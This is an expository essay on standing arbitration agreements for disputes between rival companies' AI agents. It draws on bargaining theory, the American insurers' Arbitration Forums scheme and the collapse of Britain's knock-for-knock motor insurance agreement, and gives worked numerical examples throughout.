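# Pre-agreed arbitration between AI agents of rival principals

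## Arbitration agreed in advance, and why rivals' agents might need it

In pre-agreed arbitration, people or organisations promise, before any dispute arises, that an arbitrator will decide a defined class of their disputes. Insurers and governments have used it for decades. Companies have begun to use AI agents to buy and negotiate for them, and some of these agents will deal with a competitor's agents. Several researchers have proposed pre-agreed arbitration for disputes that arise from these dealings.

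A small dispute of this kind might involve two companies that sell route-planning software to hauliers. One lacks road-closure data for a region where its rival has plenty, so its purchasing agent orders a file from the rival's sales agent for $10,000. The purchasing agent checks the file, rejects it and withholds payment. The order in the buyer's log is for closures confirmed within the past day, but the seller's log has "within the past week", a change the sales agent proposed late in the exchange and entered as final when the purchasing agent didn't object. No human read the messages at the time. The seller wants its $10,000, while the buyer wants to pay nothing, though it still has a copy of the file.

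The two companies can disagree without either one lying. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how two agents can exchange a correctly formatted message but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline". It adds that the companies' logs stay separate unless someone has built a way to join them. Each company can then insist that its agent acted correctly. Banks face a similar problem with consumers. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

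The data dispute is invented, and real disputes between two AI agents are probably still rare. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found agents working mostly inside one organisation or in narrow customer-service roles. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are human.

### The parties and the promise

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, without a human approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who bears the legal consequences. The principal matters because US law does not hold the software itself responsible when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). A ruling against the sales agent would therefore be worthless, but the company that runs it might have to pay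 $10,000.

A dispute can also involve the principal's instructions to its agent. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". An agent with permission to pay $10,000 may have had no permission to accept older data. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 halfway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The fault lies in the buyer's systems, but the seller has a record of the deal and may already have set stock aside.

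If one company ran both agents, a manager could settle a dispute between them. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different principals, where no principal has authority over the others' agents. Under this protocol, a conflict ends by mutual agreement, by an arbitration policy that the principals adopted beforehand, or by escalation to an arbiter they all accept. Escalation here means moving a dispute to a costlier stage, such as from negotiation to arbitration, or from there to court or retaliation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), there is also no technical legal infrastructure yet that allocates liability between agents and principals across organisations in real time.

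A standing arbitration agreement is a promise, made before any dispute exists, to send a defined class of future disputes to an arbitrator, whose binding decision is called the award. The law has long recognised such promises. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 1985) wrote a model statute for countries to enact, and its definition of an arbitration agreement covers disputes "which have arisen or which may arise" between the parties in a defined legal relationship, "whether contractual or not". The agreement can be a clause in a larger contract or a separate document.

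Companies can also agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, but by then each knows which side it is on. The buyer in the data dispute holds the money and gains from delay, so it has little reason to agree to a quick decision. A year earlier, when either company might have turned out to be the buyer, both had reason to sign. Shavell (1995), in the economic analysis *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, adds that an agreement made before a dispute can change how carefully people behave, and that the parties can take this effect into account when they write it. Parties who agree afterwards ignore the effect because the conduct is already past. Shavell concludes that courts should ordinarily enforce advance agreements because they make both parties better off, and he is less sure that later agreements do.

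### Arbitration, mediation, litigation and fixed formulas

In mediation, a third person helps the parties look for a settlement, and either party can walk away. A mediator might get the two software companies to agree on $6,000 without deciding whose log is right. In litigation, a judge decides who is right and binds both sides, with authority that comes from the state and doesn't depend on the defendant's consent. An arbitrator also makes a binding decision, but has authority only because the parties granted it by contract. In *DRAssist* (2025), a study of AI tools for human adjudicators, the main division is between adjudication, by a judge or an arbitrator, and consensual processes such as mediation and negotiation.

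A fixed formula removes the need for a judge. The two companies could agree that whenever a buyer rejects a delivery, it pays half the price, whatever the logs contain. This costs almost nothing to run, and nobody has to preserve evidence. But a careless seller collects the same half as a careful one, and a buyer that rejects good data gets it for half price. A formula therefore suits companies whose gains and losses roughly even out over many disputes, and a company that loses on average has a reason to leave the agreement.

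All of these companies can still go to court, which may be the right place for a dispute over a large contract. For small claims, courts are usually too expensive, according to the legal text *Private Alternatives to the Courts*. They are also slow by the standards of software. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its principal to a deal with another organisation, the principal cannot reverse it alone, and every route to a remedy runs at human or legal speed. The great majority of contracts never come before an adjudicator, as Benson remarks in a survey of the economics of arbitration, so much of a procedure's effect comes from what the parties expect it would decide.

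### Two parties or many

An arbitration clause between two companies covers only those two, so 100 companies would need 4,950 separate contracts to cover every pair. If they all sign a single agreement instead, each promises to arbitrate with every other, including companies it has never dealt with. American insurers have such a scheme, run by an organisation called Arbitration Forums, because the insurers of two drivers who collide usually have no contract with each other. AI agents could cause similar disputes between companies that have no contract, for instance when one company's agent floods another's website with requests.

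A company that defies an award under a two-party contract damages one relationship, but a member of a scheme may lose access to all the other members if the rules allow expulsion. Members also give up the freedom to choose whom they arbitrate with and have to accept rules that suit the membership on average. Reid and colleagues distinguish frameworks that participants set up among themselves from those whose terms come from a single mediating party, such as a marketplace owner. An owner can impose terms quickly, but it may also profit from how disputes turn out.

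### The bargaining range

Suppose both software companies believe that the seller has a 60% chance of winning its $10,000 claim, that the winner takes the whole sum, and that fighting the case would cost each of them $2,000. The seller expects to gain 0.6 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $4,000 from fighting, and the buyer expects to lose 0.6 × $10,000 + $2,000 = $8,000. Both would therefore be better off settling for any payment between $4,000 and $8,000. This range of payments is called the bargaining range, and its width, $4,000, is the sum of the two sides' costs. For a claim of amount V, a chance p that the claimant wins, and costs c₁ for the claimant and c₂ for the other side, the range runs from pV − c₁ to pV + c₂.

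The model comes from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which imagines two states dividing $100. Either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both states prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Risk aversion widens this range. Fearon notes that his argument parallels work in law and economics on why some lawsuits go to trial, so it applies fairly easily to a commercial claim.

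Arbitration narrows the range when it costs less than court. The table compares a court that costs each side $2,000 with an arbitrator who costs each side $500 and is just as likely to find for the seller.

| | Court | Arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least the seller will accept | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| Most the buyer will pay | $8,000 | $6,500 |
| Optimism that closes the range | 40 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

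In the last row, the two sides can disagree about the seller's chances. If the seller estimates 70% and the buyer 50%, they can still settle when the alternative is court. With the cheap arbitrator, the seller wants at least $6,500 and the buyer will pay at most $5,500, so they go to a hearing.

### Why rational parties still fight

If a range of better settlements always exists, a fight looks like a mistake. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that bargaining well is a distinct skill, and that capable agents can still end up in outcomes that are bad for everyone. Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties fight: private information that its holder has a reason to misstate, promises that the other side cannot trust, and stakes that are hard to divide.

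Private information can lead to fights because the side that has it can bluff. Suppose the buyer has tested the file and the seller has not seen the results. If the tests found serious faults, the seller has a 30% chance of winning and the buyer will pay at most $5,000 to settle. If they found little, the seller's chance is 70% and the buyer will pay up to $9,000. The seller thinks the second case is three times as likely as the first, so it puts its overall chance of winning at 60%. The buyer would always accept a demand for $5,000. It would accept a demand for $9,000 three times in four, and otherwise the two would fight, which is worth $1,000 to the seller. The higher demand brings the seller $7,000 on average. So the seller demands $9,000, and a quarter of such disputes end in a fight that costs the pair $4,000.

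A buyer would claim to have damning test results whether or not it had them. Fearon shows that in his model, claims like this, which have no direct consequences for the speaker, change neither the demand nor the risk of a fight. Companies can hand over the evidence, which states on the brink of war mostly cannot do. But the buyer may not want to, since the tests could show a competitor how it uses the data.

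An arbitrator helps here if it has the power to call for both logs and to read confidential material without passing it to the rival. The companies can make the job easier by agreeing on acceptance criteria before the work is done. These are tests that decide whether a delivery satisfies the order. However, no arbitrator can recover a record that nobody kept, and a low fee can make bluffing more attractive. Suppose a seller thinks there is only a 30% chance that the buyer's case is weak. If the dispute would otherwise go to court, the seller does best to demand $5,000, which the buyer accepts. If it would go to arbitration at $500 a side, a safe demand that any buyer would accept brings in $3,500. An aggressive demand of $7,500, which only a buyer with a weak case would accept, brings in $4,000 on average. The seller therefore makes the aggressive demand, and 70% of such disputes go to a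 hearing. The two sides together spend an average of $700 on arbitration, whereas under the threat of court they would have settled and spent nothing.

Experiments support the general point. Records of real disputes are a poor guide, because parties tend to take only their hardest cases to a binding procedure. Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) had people bargain under several arbitration systems while keeping the spread of likely awards the same. The bargainers had more disputes when disputes cost them less. Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's last proposal, produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration. AI agents may respond to costs differently from people, but a scheme that charges nothing will probably get a lot of cases.

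Two sides can end up fighting even when neither has a secret, if one can't trust the other's promise. Suppose the buyer is short of cash and offers a $6,000 credit against next year's orders, which is in the middle of the bargaining range. The messaging service that carried the exchange deletes its copies after 90 days, and without them the seller's chance of winning drops to 10%. The buyer would then expect to lose only $3,000 by fighting, so it would have a reason to reopen the deal and offer no more than that. The seller can foresee this, so it prefers the $4,000 it expects from fighting now to the credit. The buyer lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise it will be forced to keep, or will still find worthwhile to keep, even when keeping it hurts.

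Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes this to say that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the surplus the parties would save by not fighting. He also thinks Fearon's successors relied too heavily on private information. Long civil wars continue years after each side has learned what the other can do, and more information would not have stopped them.

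An arbitrator's award of the $6,000 adds little unless a court will enforce it or other signatories will shun a company that ignores it. Powell writes that binding arbitration beats litigation when it offers about the same chances at lower cost, but offers little if the loser can go to court anyway or refuse the result. Software can partly commit a company to paying. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), one of several drafted protocols for AI agents, would put money into escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until someone decides the dispute. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Orders to pay every award promptly give the other side little assurance if the agent's owner can change them after a loss.

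Fearon finds the hard-to-divide stake the least convincing of his explanations. Two companies may both want the only licence to a data feed, but the one that gets it can pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell goes further, arguing that such a stake also involves a commitment problem. If the licence is worth $10,000 and a fight gives one company a 60% chance of it at a cost of $2,000 each, the fight is worth $4,000 to that company and $2,000 to its rival. A draw with the same odds and no costs is worth $6,000 and $4,000. Both should prefer the draw, but the loser may not honour the result.

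Powell's argument seems right for licences and money. In such disputes, an arbitrator can do what the draw does, or award the licence to one company and a payment to the other. Secrets are harder because a company cannot call its data back once another organisation has it. The buyer in the opening dispute still has the file. An arbitrator can order the buyer to delete every copy, but may have no way to check that it has.

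*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a fight, and that chance partly determines which disputes turn into one. This gives companies a reason to promise arbitration for a whole class of disputes, since they cannot tell in advance which few will need it.

### What a scheme has to withstand

Whether such a promise is worth making depends first on whether the loser will comply. A company that has just lost will compare the consequences of paying with those of repudiation, which means refusing to accept an award or to continue an arbitration it had agreed to. Would it comply if the award were large or humiliating?

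The fee for escalating a dispute is hard to set. A fee that a large company would barely notice can shut out a small one, but if the fee is trivial for everyone, it encourages the gambling seller described above. The problem is harder if AI agents can prepare and file a claim for almost nothing.

Arbitration can be corrupted when the arbitrator has a stake in the result or a party tampers with its own records. Collusion is another form of corruption, in which the parties cooperate secretly or unlawfully at the expense of someone they should serve or compete with. Rivals who meet regularly to settle disputes can also use those meetings to fix prices, and an arbitrator who hears only from them may never notice.

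An arbitration scheme may collapse if members who keep losing leave, or if one loser defies an award and the other members decide that awards no longer mean much. A scheme that works as its founders intended can also fail once its members find that they would do better without it.

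## How American insurers arbitrate claims against each other

American insurers set up Arbitration Forums, a not-for-profit organisation, to decide their claims against each other. Most of its cases come from car accidents. An insurer that pays for a customer's repair gains the right, known as subrogation, to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. The other driver usually has an insurer too, so the two insurers dispute who was at fault or what the repair should have cost.

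The scheme began in New York in 1943, when members of the city's Claim Managers' Council agreed to arbitrate certain car-damage claims among themselves. At first it served only members of two trade associations in the New York area, according to Arbitration Forums' *History of AF*. By 1951 insurers elsewhere had seen that the scheme reduced litigation, and an industry committee rewrote the agreement for the whole country. By the late 1960s the scheme was closing almost 100,000 cases a year. Running it took up more and more of the committee's meetings, so in 1967 the industry gave the job to an independent committee. That committee became a corporation in 1981.

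Arbitration Forums resolved nearly 520,000 disputes worth more than $2.4 billion in 2011, and over 85% of them involved car collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolved Record Number of Inter-Insurer Claims Disputes in 2011* (2012). Members filed over 1.1 million disputes in 2023, according to an earlier version of Arbitration Forums' *About Us*, and 1.1 million in 2025, according to the current version. In 2025 they also sent each other 2.3 million subrogation demands, and the demands and disputes together were worth almost $27 billion. The organisation has over 5,100 members, including companies that insure themselves. The earlier version gave over 5,400.

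### One claim from demand to payment

Suppose a driver insured by Alder changes lanes without signalling, and a speeding driver insured by Birch hits the car. Both insurers are invented, but a reference guide from Arbitration Forums (2025) gives a similar collision as an example of a typical dispute. The repair costs $8,500. Alder's customer pays the first $500, the policy's deductible, and Alder pays the other $8,000. Alder believes the speeding driver was mostly to blame and asks Birch for the money, but Birch offers only half.

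The two insurers are supposed to try to settle before either files a case, though to meet this duty the filer only has to identify the other side's customer and claim. They can bargain through E-Subro Hub, a free online system for exchanging demands and documents. An offer made there does not bind Birch in a later arbitration, as Arbitration Forums' *News Overview* reminded members in December 2025. Birch can therefore offer half without conceding that its driver was half at fault.

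If they can't agree, Alder files its case online and pays a $50 fee. It has to attach its evidence when it files and can't amend the filing later, though it can reply if Birch disputes the repair bill or argues that the case doesn't belong in arbitration. Under the rules Arbitration Forums (2025) has applied since October 2024, Birch gets 30 days' notice of its response deadline. It can buy one extension, currently of 15 days. Either insurer can postpone the case for a year, for example while Birch finds out whether injury claims will use up its customer's policy, but the other can challenge the delay. If Birch spent $3,000 repairing its own customer's car and wants some of that back from Alder, it normally has to make that claim in its response or lose it.

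An employee of a third insurer then decides the case, usually by reading the file with nobody else present. A company can join by telephone, but only to answer the arbitrator's questions. For claims of $15,000 or more, either side can pay for a panel of three arbitrators. If Birch has not disputed the $8,000, the arbitrator checks only that the paperwork supports the figure, not whether the repair was overpriced.

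The arbitrator applies local law. If the state divides losses by fault and the arbitrator puts 60% of the blame on Birch's driver, Birch owes Alder 60% of $8,000, or $4,800, plus 60% of the deductible, or $300. Alder owes Birch 40% of $3,000, or $1,200.

Cases usually reach a hearing less than 90 days after filing, according to Arbitration Forums' *Membership*. If the decision appears on 1 June, Birch has until 1 July to pay. If Birch doesn't pay, Alder sends a request for payment, and then a second on 31 July. From 30 August, Alder can sue to collect the award, along with interest and its legal costs.

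### What members promise

A company that signs Arbitration Forums' *Automobile Subrogation Arbitration Agreement* gives up the right to sue other members over car damage. If it sues one anyway, it must drop the suit within 60 days of learning that the other company is a member, and a court may make it pay the other company's costs if it refuses. The agreement also covers claims that were open when a company joined, unless someone had already sued over them. A member therefore can't arbitrate the cases it expects to win and litigate the rest. A non-member can take part in an individual case only if every company involved consents, and it pays double the normal fee if it files. Arbitration Forums says the consent rule is meant to stop non-members from choosing which cases to arbitrate when members cannot.

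Members must arbitrate claims for up to $100,000 of damage they have paid for. A larger claim can be arbitrated only if everyone consents or the claimant reduces it to the limit. An insurer that paid $110,000 can file for $100,000, but if the other driver was half at fault, it will get $50,000 rather than $55,000. The limit applies to each vehicle separately, so one pile-up can lead to several awards against the same insurer. Still, no member has to let a single arbitrator decide a multimillion-dollar claim, and the limit restricts how much a member could gain by defying any one award.

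Several exclusions protect customers, who never signed the agreement. An insurer does not have to arbitrate if the award might exceed its customer's policy limit, or if the policy lets it settle only with the customer's consent. It can also decline if the customer's premium depends directly on the losses paid, since an award could raise the premium.

Another exclusion applies when an insurer has denied coverage, perhaps because the customer broke a condition of the policy. Without it, an arbitrator could make an insurer pay for an accident it does not cover. But an insurer that expected to lose could misuse the exclusion to avoid arbitration. Birch would normally have to produce its letter refusing to cover its own driver, so a false denial would leave its customer without protection. If Birch says instead that no policy existed on the day of the accident, the organisation accepts this in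 good faith. In either case, if Birch later admits that it did cover the driver, it has to repay Alder's legal costs in court and the fee for filing the case again.

Nobody can appeal a decision in a car case, even if the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The organisation does correct clerical errors, such as bad arithmetic or confusing the two parties. It also corrects decisions on points that were not in dispute, such as a cut to a repair bill that nobody had challenged. Members can appeal in property cases of $10,000 or more for a fee of $1,000, which would be a fifth of Alder's award.

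The finding that Birch's driver was 60% at fault has almost no effect outside the case. If Alder's customer was injured and sues Birch's driver for $500,000, the finding does not bind the court. This keeps the arbitration cheap, because otherwise Birch would have to defend a claim for a few thousand dollars as if $300,000 depended on it, and would probably hire lawyers and accident experts. The main exception is a later claim by Alder for further damage from the same accident, where the original finding still applies. Decisions are also confidential, although Arbitration Forums had to remind members of this in 2026 after customers called to ask about the decisions in their cases.

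A member can leave on 60 days' written notice, but it must still see through any case that is pending or filed during the notice period, and comply with the result. Birch therefore can't lose a case on 1 June and then resign to avoid paying. The organisation can also expel a member that breaks the agreement or the rules.

### Hidden evidence and borrowed arbitrators

Alder can see a list of the kinds of evidence Birch has submitted, but not most of the documents. In car cases, both sides can read the evidence about the cost of the damage, though they may not copy it for use in another claim. Unlike in a lawsuit, neither side can force the other to hand over documents.

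This saves time, and it lets a company show the arbitrator an internal document without giving it to a competitor. The two software companies with the disputed road-closure file would probably want the same protection. But Alder can't answer a witness statement it has never read, so an error in the statement may go unnoticed. Secrecy also doesn't help the two sides settle, because each may still be bluffing about what its evidence shows.

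Even if Birch never responds, Alder wins only if the arbitrator decides that Alder's evidence makes its account more likely than not. This rule protects an insurer whose staff missed a deadline. It also removes much of the reward for filing thousands of weak claims in the hope that some will go unanswered, which would be more tempting if AI agents did the filing.

More than 6,700 claims professionals employed by the members serve as arbitrators. If most filings reach a decision, the average arbitrator hears roughly 160 cases a year. Arbitration Forums requires them to have at least three years of claims experience and a supervisor's approval. Arbitrators may not hear cases in which they or their employers have a material interest, and the parties may not contact them. Freelance adjusters can't serve, because they may work for many members at once. Arbitration Forums' *Use of Artificial Intelligence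 (AI) and Large Language Models (LLM) in Arbitration* also forbids arbitrators to let AI tools influence their decisions.

The arbitrators work for competing insurers, which could bias them. A claims adjuster probably shares the insurance industry's outlook, but this matters little when both parties are insurers. A more serious concern is that an arbitrator whose employer files more claims than it receives might favour claimants, since the employer would gain if arbitrators generally did so. But one arbitrator can do little to influence the others, because a decision binds only its parties and other members don't see it. Personal grudges are also possible because the arbitrator's name appears on the decision. The organisation recommends that arbitrators step aside if hearing a case against a former employer or an old adversary would look improper.

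Getting members to do their share of the work has been harder. A member can save staff time by filing cases and leaving other companies to hear them. In 2004 Arbitration Forums removed the duty to provide arbitrators from its agreements because it seemed too obvious to need stating. Its board decided to restore the duty in 2019, and each member must now hear as many cases as it files. Under the *Member Participation Policy* (2020), Arbitration Forums can suspend the cases of a member that falls short or move them to the back of the queue. It can also charge the member for substitute arbitrators, or expel it.

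### Fees and litigation costs

A member pays $50 to file a car claim, up from $42 before July 2026. Arbitration Forums' *Fee Schedule Changes* (2026) sets the fee at $60 from January 2027. According to Arbitration Forums' *Upcoming Changes to the Filing Fee Schedule*, the increase will pay for new technology and follows more than 40 years of fairly flat fees. The filer pays the fee even if it settles before the hearing. The other side pays no fee unless it makes a claim of its own or asks for something extra, such as more time.

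ProPublica's *Arbitration Forums Inc* shows from tax filings that the organisation earned $52.7 million from its services in 2023. That is about $48 for each of the 1.1 million disputes filed that year, which gives a rough check on the cost of filing. It leaves out the members' own work. If, for illustration, a filer spent an hour preparing a case and another hearing someone else's in return, at $60 an hour, the cost would rise from about $50 to about $170.

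A lawsuit probably costs much more, although the organisation's estimate of the savings is hard to assess. According to PropertyCasualty360, its chief executive said in 2008 that it saved insurers more than $700 million a year in litigation costs while resolving over 475,000 disputes. That is almost $1,500 per dispute. Claims Journal reported the same $700 million for 2011, when the organisation resolved nearly 45,000 more disputes, so the figure may be a standing estimate rather than a yearly count. Neither report explains how he calculated it.

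The estimate may also count lawsuits that would never have happened. Arbitration Forums tells self-insured companies that claimants often abandon small claims because litigation costs more than the claims are worth. Arbitrating such a claim saves no legal costs and adds a fee and some staff time, though the resulting transfer of money between companies may be fairer. The organisation also advertises that members recover an average of $38 for every dollar spent on filing fees. Most of that money comes from other members, so it is not a profit for the industry as a whole.

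Low costs also narrow the bargaining range. If the arbitration costs Alder $170 in all and Birch $60 in staff time, the range on Alder's $8,000 claim is $230 wide. If Alder expects the arbitrator to put 60% of the blame on Birch's driver and Birch expects 50%, they are $800 apart and will go to a hearing. In 2025 members filed about one dispute for every two online demands. This suggests that members don't try very hard to avoid a hearing, though it isn't a true failure rate for negotiation because some disputes may never have passed through the online system.

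### When a costly award is worth obeying

Suppose first that courts would not enforce awards, so a member that refuses to pay loses only its membership. Let D be its one-off gain from refusing, which equals the award. Let S be what membership saves it each year compared with litigating the same disputes. The discount factor d is what a dollar received next year is worth to the member today. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents.

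A member that pays the award keeps its savings from next year onwards. Their value today is

V = dS + d²S + d³S + …

Multiplying V by d gives the same series without its first term. So V − dV = dS, and therefore V = dS/(1 − d). A member that refuses to pay gains D and loses V, so it obeys the award if

D ≤ dS/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times the yearly saving. Suppose an award is $100,000, the most that a member normally has to accept for one vehicle, and membership saves an illustrative $1,500 per dispute. An insurer with 500 disputes a year saves $750,000, so its membership is worth $6.75 million and it will pay the award. An insurer with five disputes a year saves $7,500, so its membership is worth $67,500 and it would gain $32,500 by refusing to pay.

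The saving of $1,500 per dispute is probably too high for a single member. It is close to the organisation's own estimate, which seems to cover both sides of a dispute and may include the cost of lawsuits that would never have happened. The table therefore also shows what membership is worth if a member saves only $300 per dispute.

| Disputes a year | Value of membership at $1,500 a dispute | Value of membership at $300 a dispute |
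| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $13,500 | $2,700 |
| 5 | $67,500 | $13,500 |
| 8 | $108,000 | $21,600 |
| 38 | $513,000 | $102,600 |
| 500 | $6,750,000 | $1,350,000 |

The large insurer pays the $100,000 award in either case, but the number of disputes a smaller member needs before it will pay rises from eight a year to 38. But most awards are far smaller. The average dispute in 2011 was worth about $4,600, and at $1,500 a dispute, even a member with one case a year would pay an award of that size to stay in the arbitration agreement.

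The discount factor d also depends on how long the member expects the scheme to last. If there is a 20% chance each year that it will end, d falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and membership is worth about 2.6 times the yearly saving instead of nine times. For a member with eight disputes a year that each save $1,500, that is a drop from $108,000 to about $31,000. Doubts about whether a scheme will last can therefore help to end it, because they give members a reason to stop paying. An insurer about to close has almost no reason to pay unless someone can force it to. A new scheme for companies that use AI agents would have few disputes per member and an uncertain future, so it would probably need another way to get members to pay at first, such as a deposit in escrow.

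The threat of expulsion must also be believable. Expelling a large insurer would force every other member to take its claims against that insurer back to court, so the members might prefer to overlook one unpaid award. Suppose the large insurer in the table thinks there is only a 10% chance of expulsion. Its expected loss from refusing to pay $100,000 is then $675,000 at $1,500 a dispute, which is still enough to make it pay, but only $135,000 at $300 a dispute, which is barely enough.

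Some members may not save anything. Arbitration makes small claims worth pursuing, which helps companies that file many of them and hurts companies that mostly have to pay. A delivery company whose drivers cause many minor accidents might save on lawyers but still lose money by belonging, if the other side would otherwise have abandoned most of those claims. S is then negative, and the company would do better to leave even if it never received an award it disliked. An insurer with careful drivers, by contrast, would rather have an arbitrator decide who was at fault than use a formula like Britain's old knock-for-knock agreement, under which each insurer paid for its own customers' cars.

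### Courts, regulators and repeated dealings

Courts enforce the awards. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate valid in interstate commerce, and state laws add to it. The insurer State Farm asked a New York court to set aside an award in favour of Statewide Insurance. The court refused, and in 2010 an appeal court upheld the refusal and confirmed the award (Justia, 2010).

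Court enforcement greatly reduces the gain from refusing to pay. Suppose a court would enforce a $100,000 award 95% of the time and add $5,000 for interest and costs. A member that refuses has a 5% chance of saving $100,000 and a 95% chance of losing an extra $5,000. On average it saves $5,000 and loses $4,750, for an expected gain of only $250. Expulsion would cost even a member with one dispute a year more than that. Courts therefore matter most for small members, since a large insurer would usually have enough reason to pay without them.

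An insurer that habitually ignored awards might also attract the attention of state regulators, who license it in each state where it sells policies and examine how it handles claims. According to Arbitration Forums, Delaware, Kentucky, Minnesota and New York require insurers to arbitrate disputes with each other over personal injury protection, a kind of car insurance that covers medical bills. An insurer can't avoid this duty by leaving the agreement.

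Alder and Birch will also meet again, often with their roles reversed. If Birch refuses to pay, Alder may hold back payment the next time it loses to Birch. An insurer that files about as many claims as it receives has little reason to want rules that favour either side, so members can agree on the rules more easily. Companies that trade through AI agents may switch roles less often. A company that only sells data would usually be the one demanding payment, so it and its customers might never agree on who should have to prove that a file was faulty.

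## Why Britain's motor insurers ended their knock-for-knock agreement

From at least the 1920s until the mid-1990s, most British motor insurers settled damage claims between themselves without deciding who was at fault. When two cars collided, each insurer paid for its own customer's car, if the policy covered it, and claimed nothing from the other. The industry called this knock-for-knock. It collapsed even though it was cheaper to run than the arbitration scheme that American insurers still use.

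### How the formula worked

Knock-for-knock was a network of contracts between pairs of insurers. The trade magazine Commercial Motor (1925) printed a typical clause, under which each company bore its own loss "within the limits of its policy, irrespective of legal liability". Some pairs preferred a half-and-half agreement, under which they shared the cost equally. If only one owner claimed, for £40 of damage, each insurer paid £20.

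The agreement involved no hearing or arbitrator. Vann (1970) reported in *The knock-for knock agreement* the industry's view that the system kept costs down by avoiding detailed investigations and lawsuits, and that it got claims paid quickly. It seemed to let a careless driver's insurer escape some of its liability. The usual answer, repeated in Commercial Motor's *Don't knock the knock-for-knock* (1978), was that gains and losses would even out over many accidents.

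Customers were less happy, mostly because of the no-claims bonus, a discount for drivers who haven't claimed. A blameless driver was supposed to keep it if the agreement was the only reason the insurer hadn't recovered its money. But an official at the insurer decided who was to blame, and the insurer could charge more if the driver lost the discount. The agreement also didn't stop customers from suing each other. In *Morley v. Moore* (1936, Lloyd's Law Reports), a driver whose insurer had paid for the damage to his car, less a £5 excess, still sued the other driver for the full amount.

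### Who gained and who lost

Comprehensive cover pays for damage to the customer's own car, whoever caused it. Third-party cover pays only for the harm the customer does to others. Suppose all of insurer A's customers have comprehensive cover and all of insurer B's have only third-party cover. A's customers collide with B's 1,000 times in a year, each collision does £1,000 of damage to each car, and each insurer's drivers cause half of the collisions.

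Under knock-for-knock, A pays £1.0 million for its own customers' cars. In the 500 collisions that A's drivers caused, B's customers can't claim on their own policies, so they claim against A's drivers, which costs A another £0.5 million, for a total of £1.5 million. B pays nothing, because it doesn't insure its customers' cars against damage and A has promised not to bill it for the collisions B's drivers caused.

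Without the agreement, A can recover £0.5 million from B for those collisions. A then pays £1.0 million and B pays £0.5 million. So A gains by leaving if recovering each of the 500 claims costs it less than £1,000.

The same calculation works for less extreme cases. Let a and b be the shares of A's and B's customers who have comprehensive cover, N the number of collisions and D the damage to each car. With the agreement, A pays for its comprehensive customers' cars in every collision, and for B's third-party customers' cars in the half that A's drivers caused:

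ND × (a + (1 − b)/2)

Without it, A pays only for the half its drivers caused, but there it covers all of B's customers' cars as well as its own comprehensive customers' cars:

ND × (1 + a)/2

The agreement therefore costs A the difference, ND × (a − b)/2. If the two shares are equal, it costs A nothing.

| A's customers with comprehensive cover | B's customers with comprehensive cover | What the agreement costs A | A gains by leaving if each recovery costs less than |
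| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | £500,000 | £1,000 |
| 90% | 50% | £200,000 | £444 |
| 90% | 80% | £50,000 | £111 |
| 90% | 90% | £0 | Never gains |

These thresholds are slightly too high, since A would also have to handle claims from B. But they show why insurers with similar customers could accept the formula. At £200 per recovery, A would stay in the agreement in the third row and leave it in the second.

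Leaving can benefit A even though it makes the two insurers worse off together. In the first row, 500 recoveries at £200 each would cost £100,000, but A would still be £400,000 better off. B could in principle pay A between £400,000 and £500,000 a year to stay, and both would gain, but they would have to renegotiate the payment whenever either company's customers changed.

The formula also penalises an insurer with careful drivers. If everyone has comprehensive cover and A's drivers cause only 400 of the 1,000 collisions, A pays £1.0 million under knock-for-knock and would pay £0.8 million without it.

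### How the agreement fell apart

A price cartel known as the tariff had kept the insurers' customers similar, according to *Motor insurance myth hits the crash barrier* by Richardson (1996), who managed motor schemes at the RAC, a motoring organisation. Members of the tariff had to charge exactly the same premiums, so they ended up with similar customers and, in particular, a similar mix of comprehensive and third-party policies. New insurers then refused to join any trade agreement, set their own prices and targeted the drivers they wanted. Their competition ended the tariff, and over a number of years insurers' customers became less alike.

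Some insurers went further and built their business around the formula. Newman, in *Niche and easy?*, describes "wily underwriters" who sold large volumes of third-party, fire and theft cover to make the agreement work in their favour. They grew fast at the expense of other insurers, usually larger ones, that might be slow to notice. This is selection against a fixed formula, in which a party changes the mix of cases it brings so that it does better under the formula. Insurer B can do this without lying about any accident or breaking the contract.

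The insurers tried to fix the agreement by using a "like-for-like" version that applied only if both drivers had comprehensive cover, according to *Improving Inter-Insurer Relationships for the Benefit of the Customer* (2012), a report by the Claims Faculty of the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body. In the example above, this version would have excluded all 1,000 collisions. That would have ended A's subsidy to B, but also the saving on paperwork, and it would not have helped an insurer with careful drivers. The insurers soon dropped this version too.

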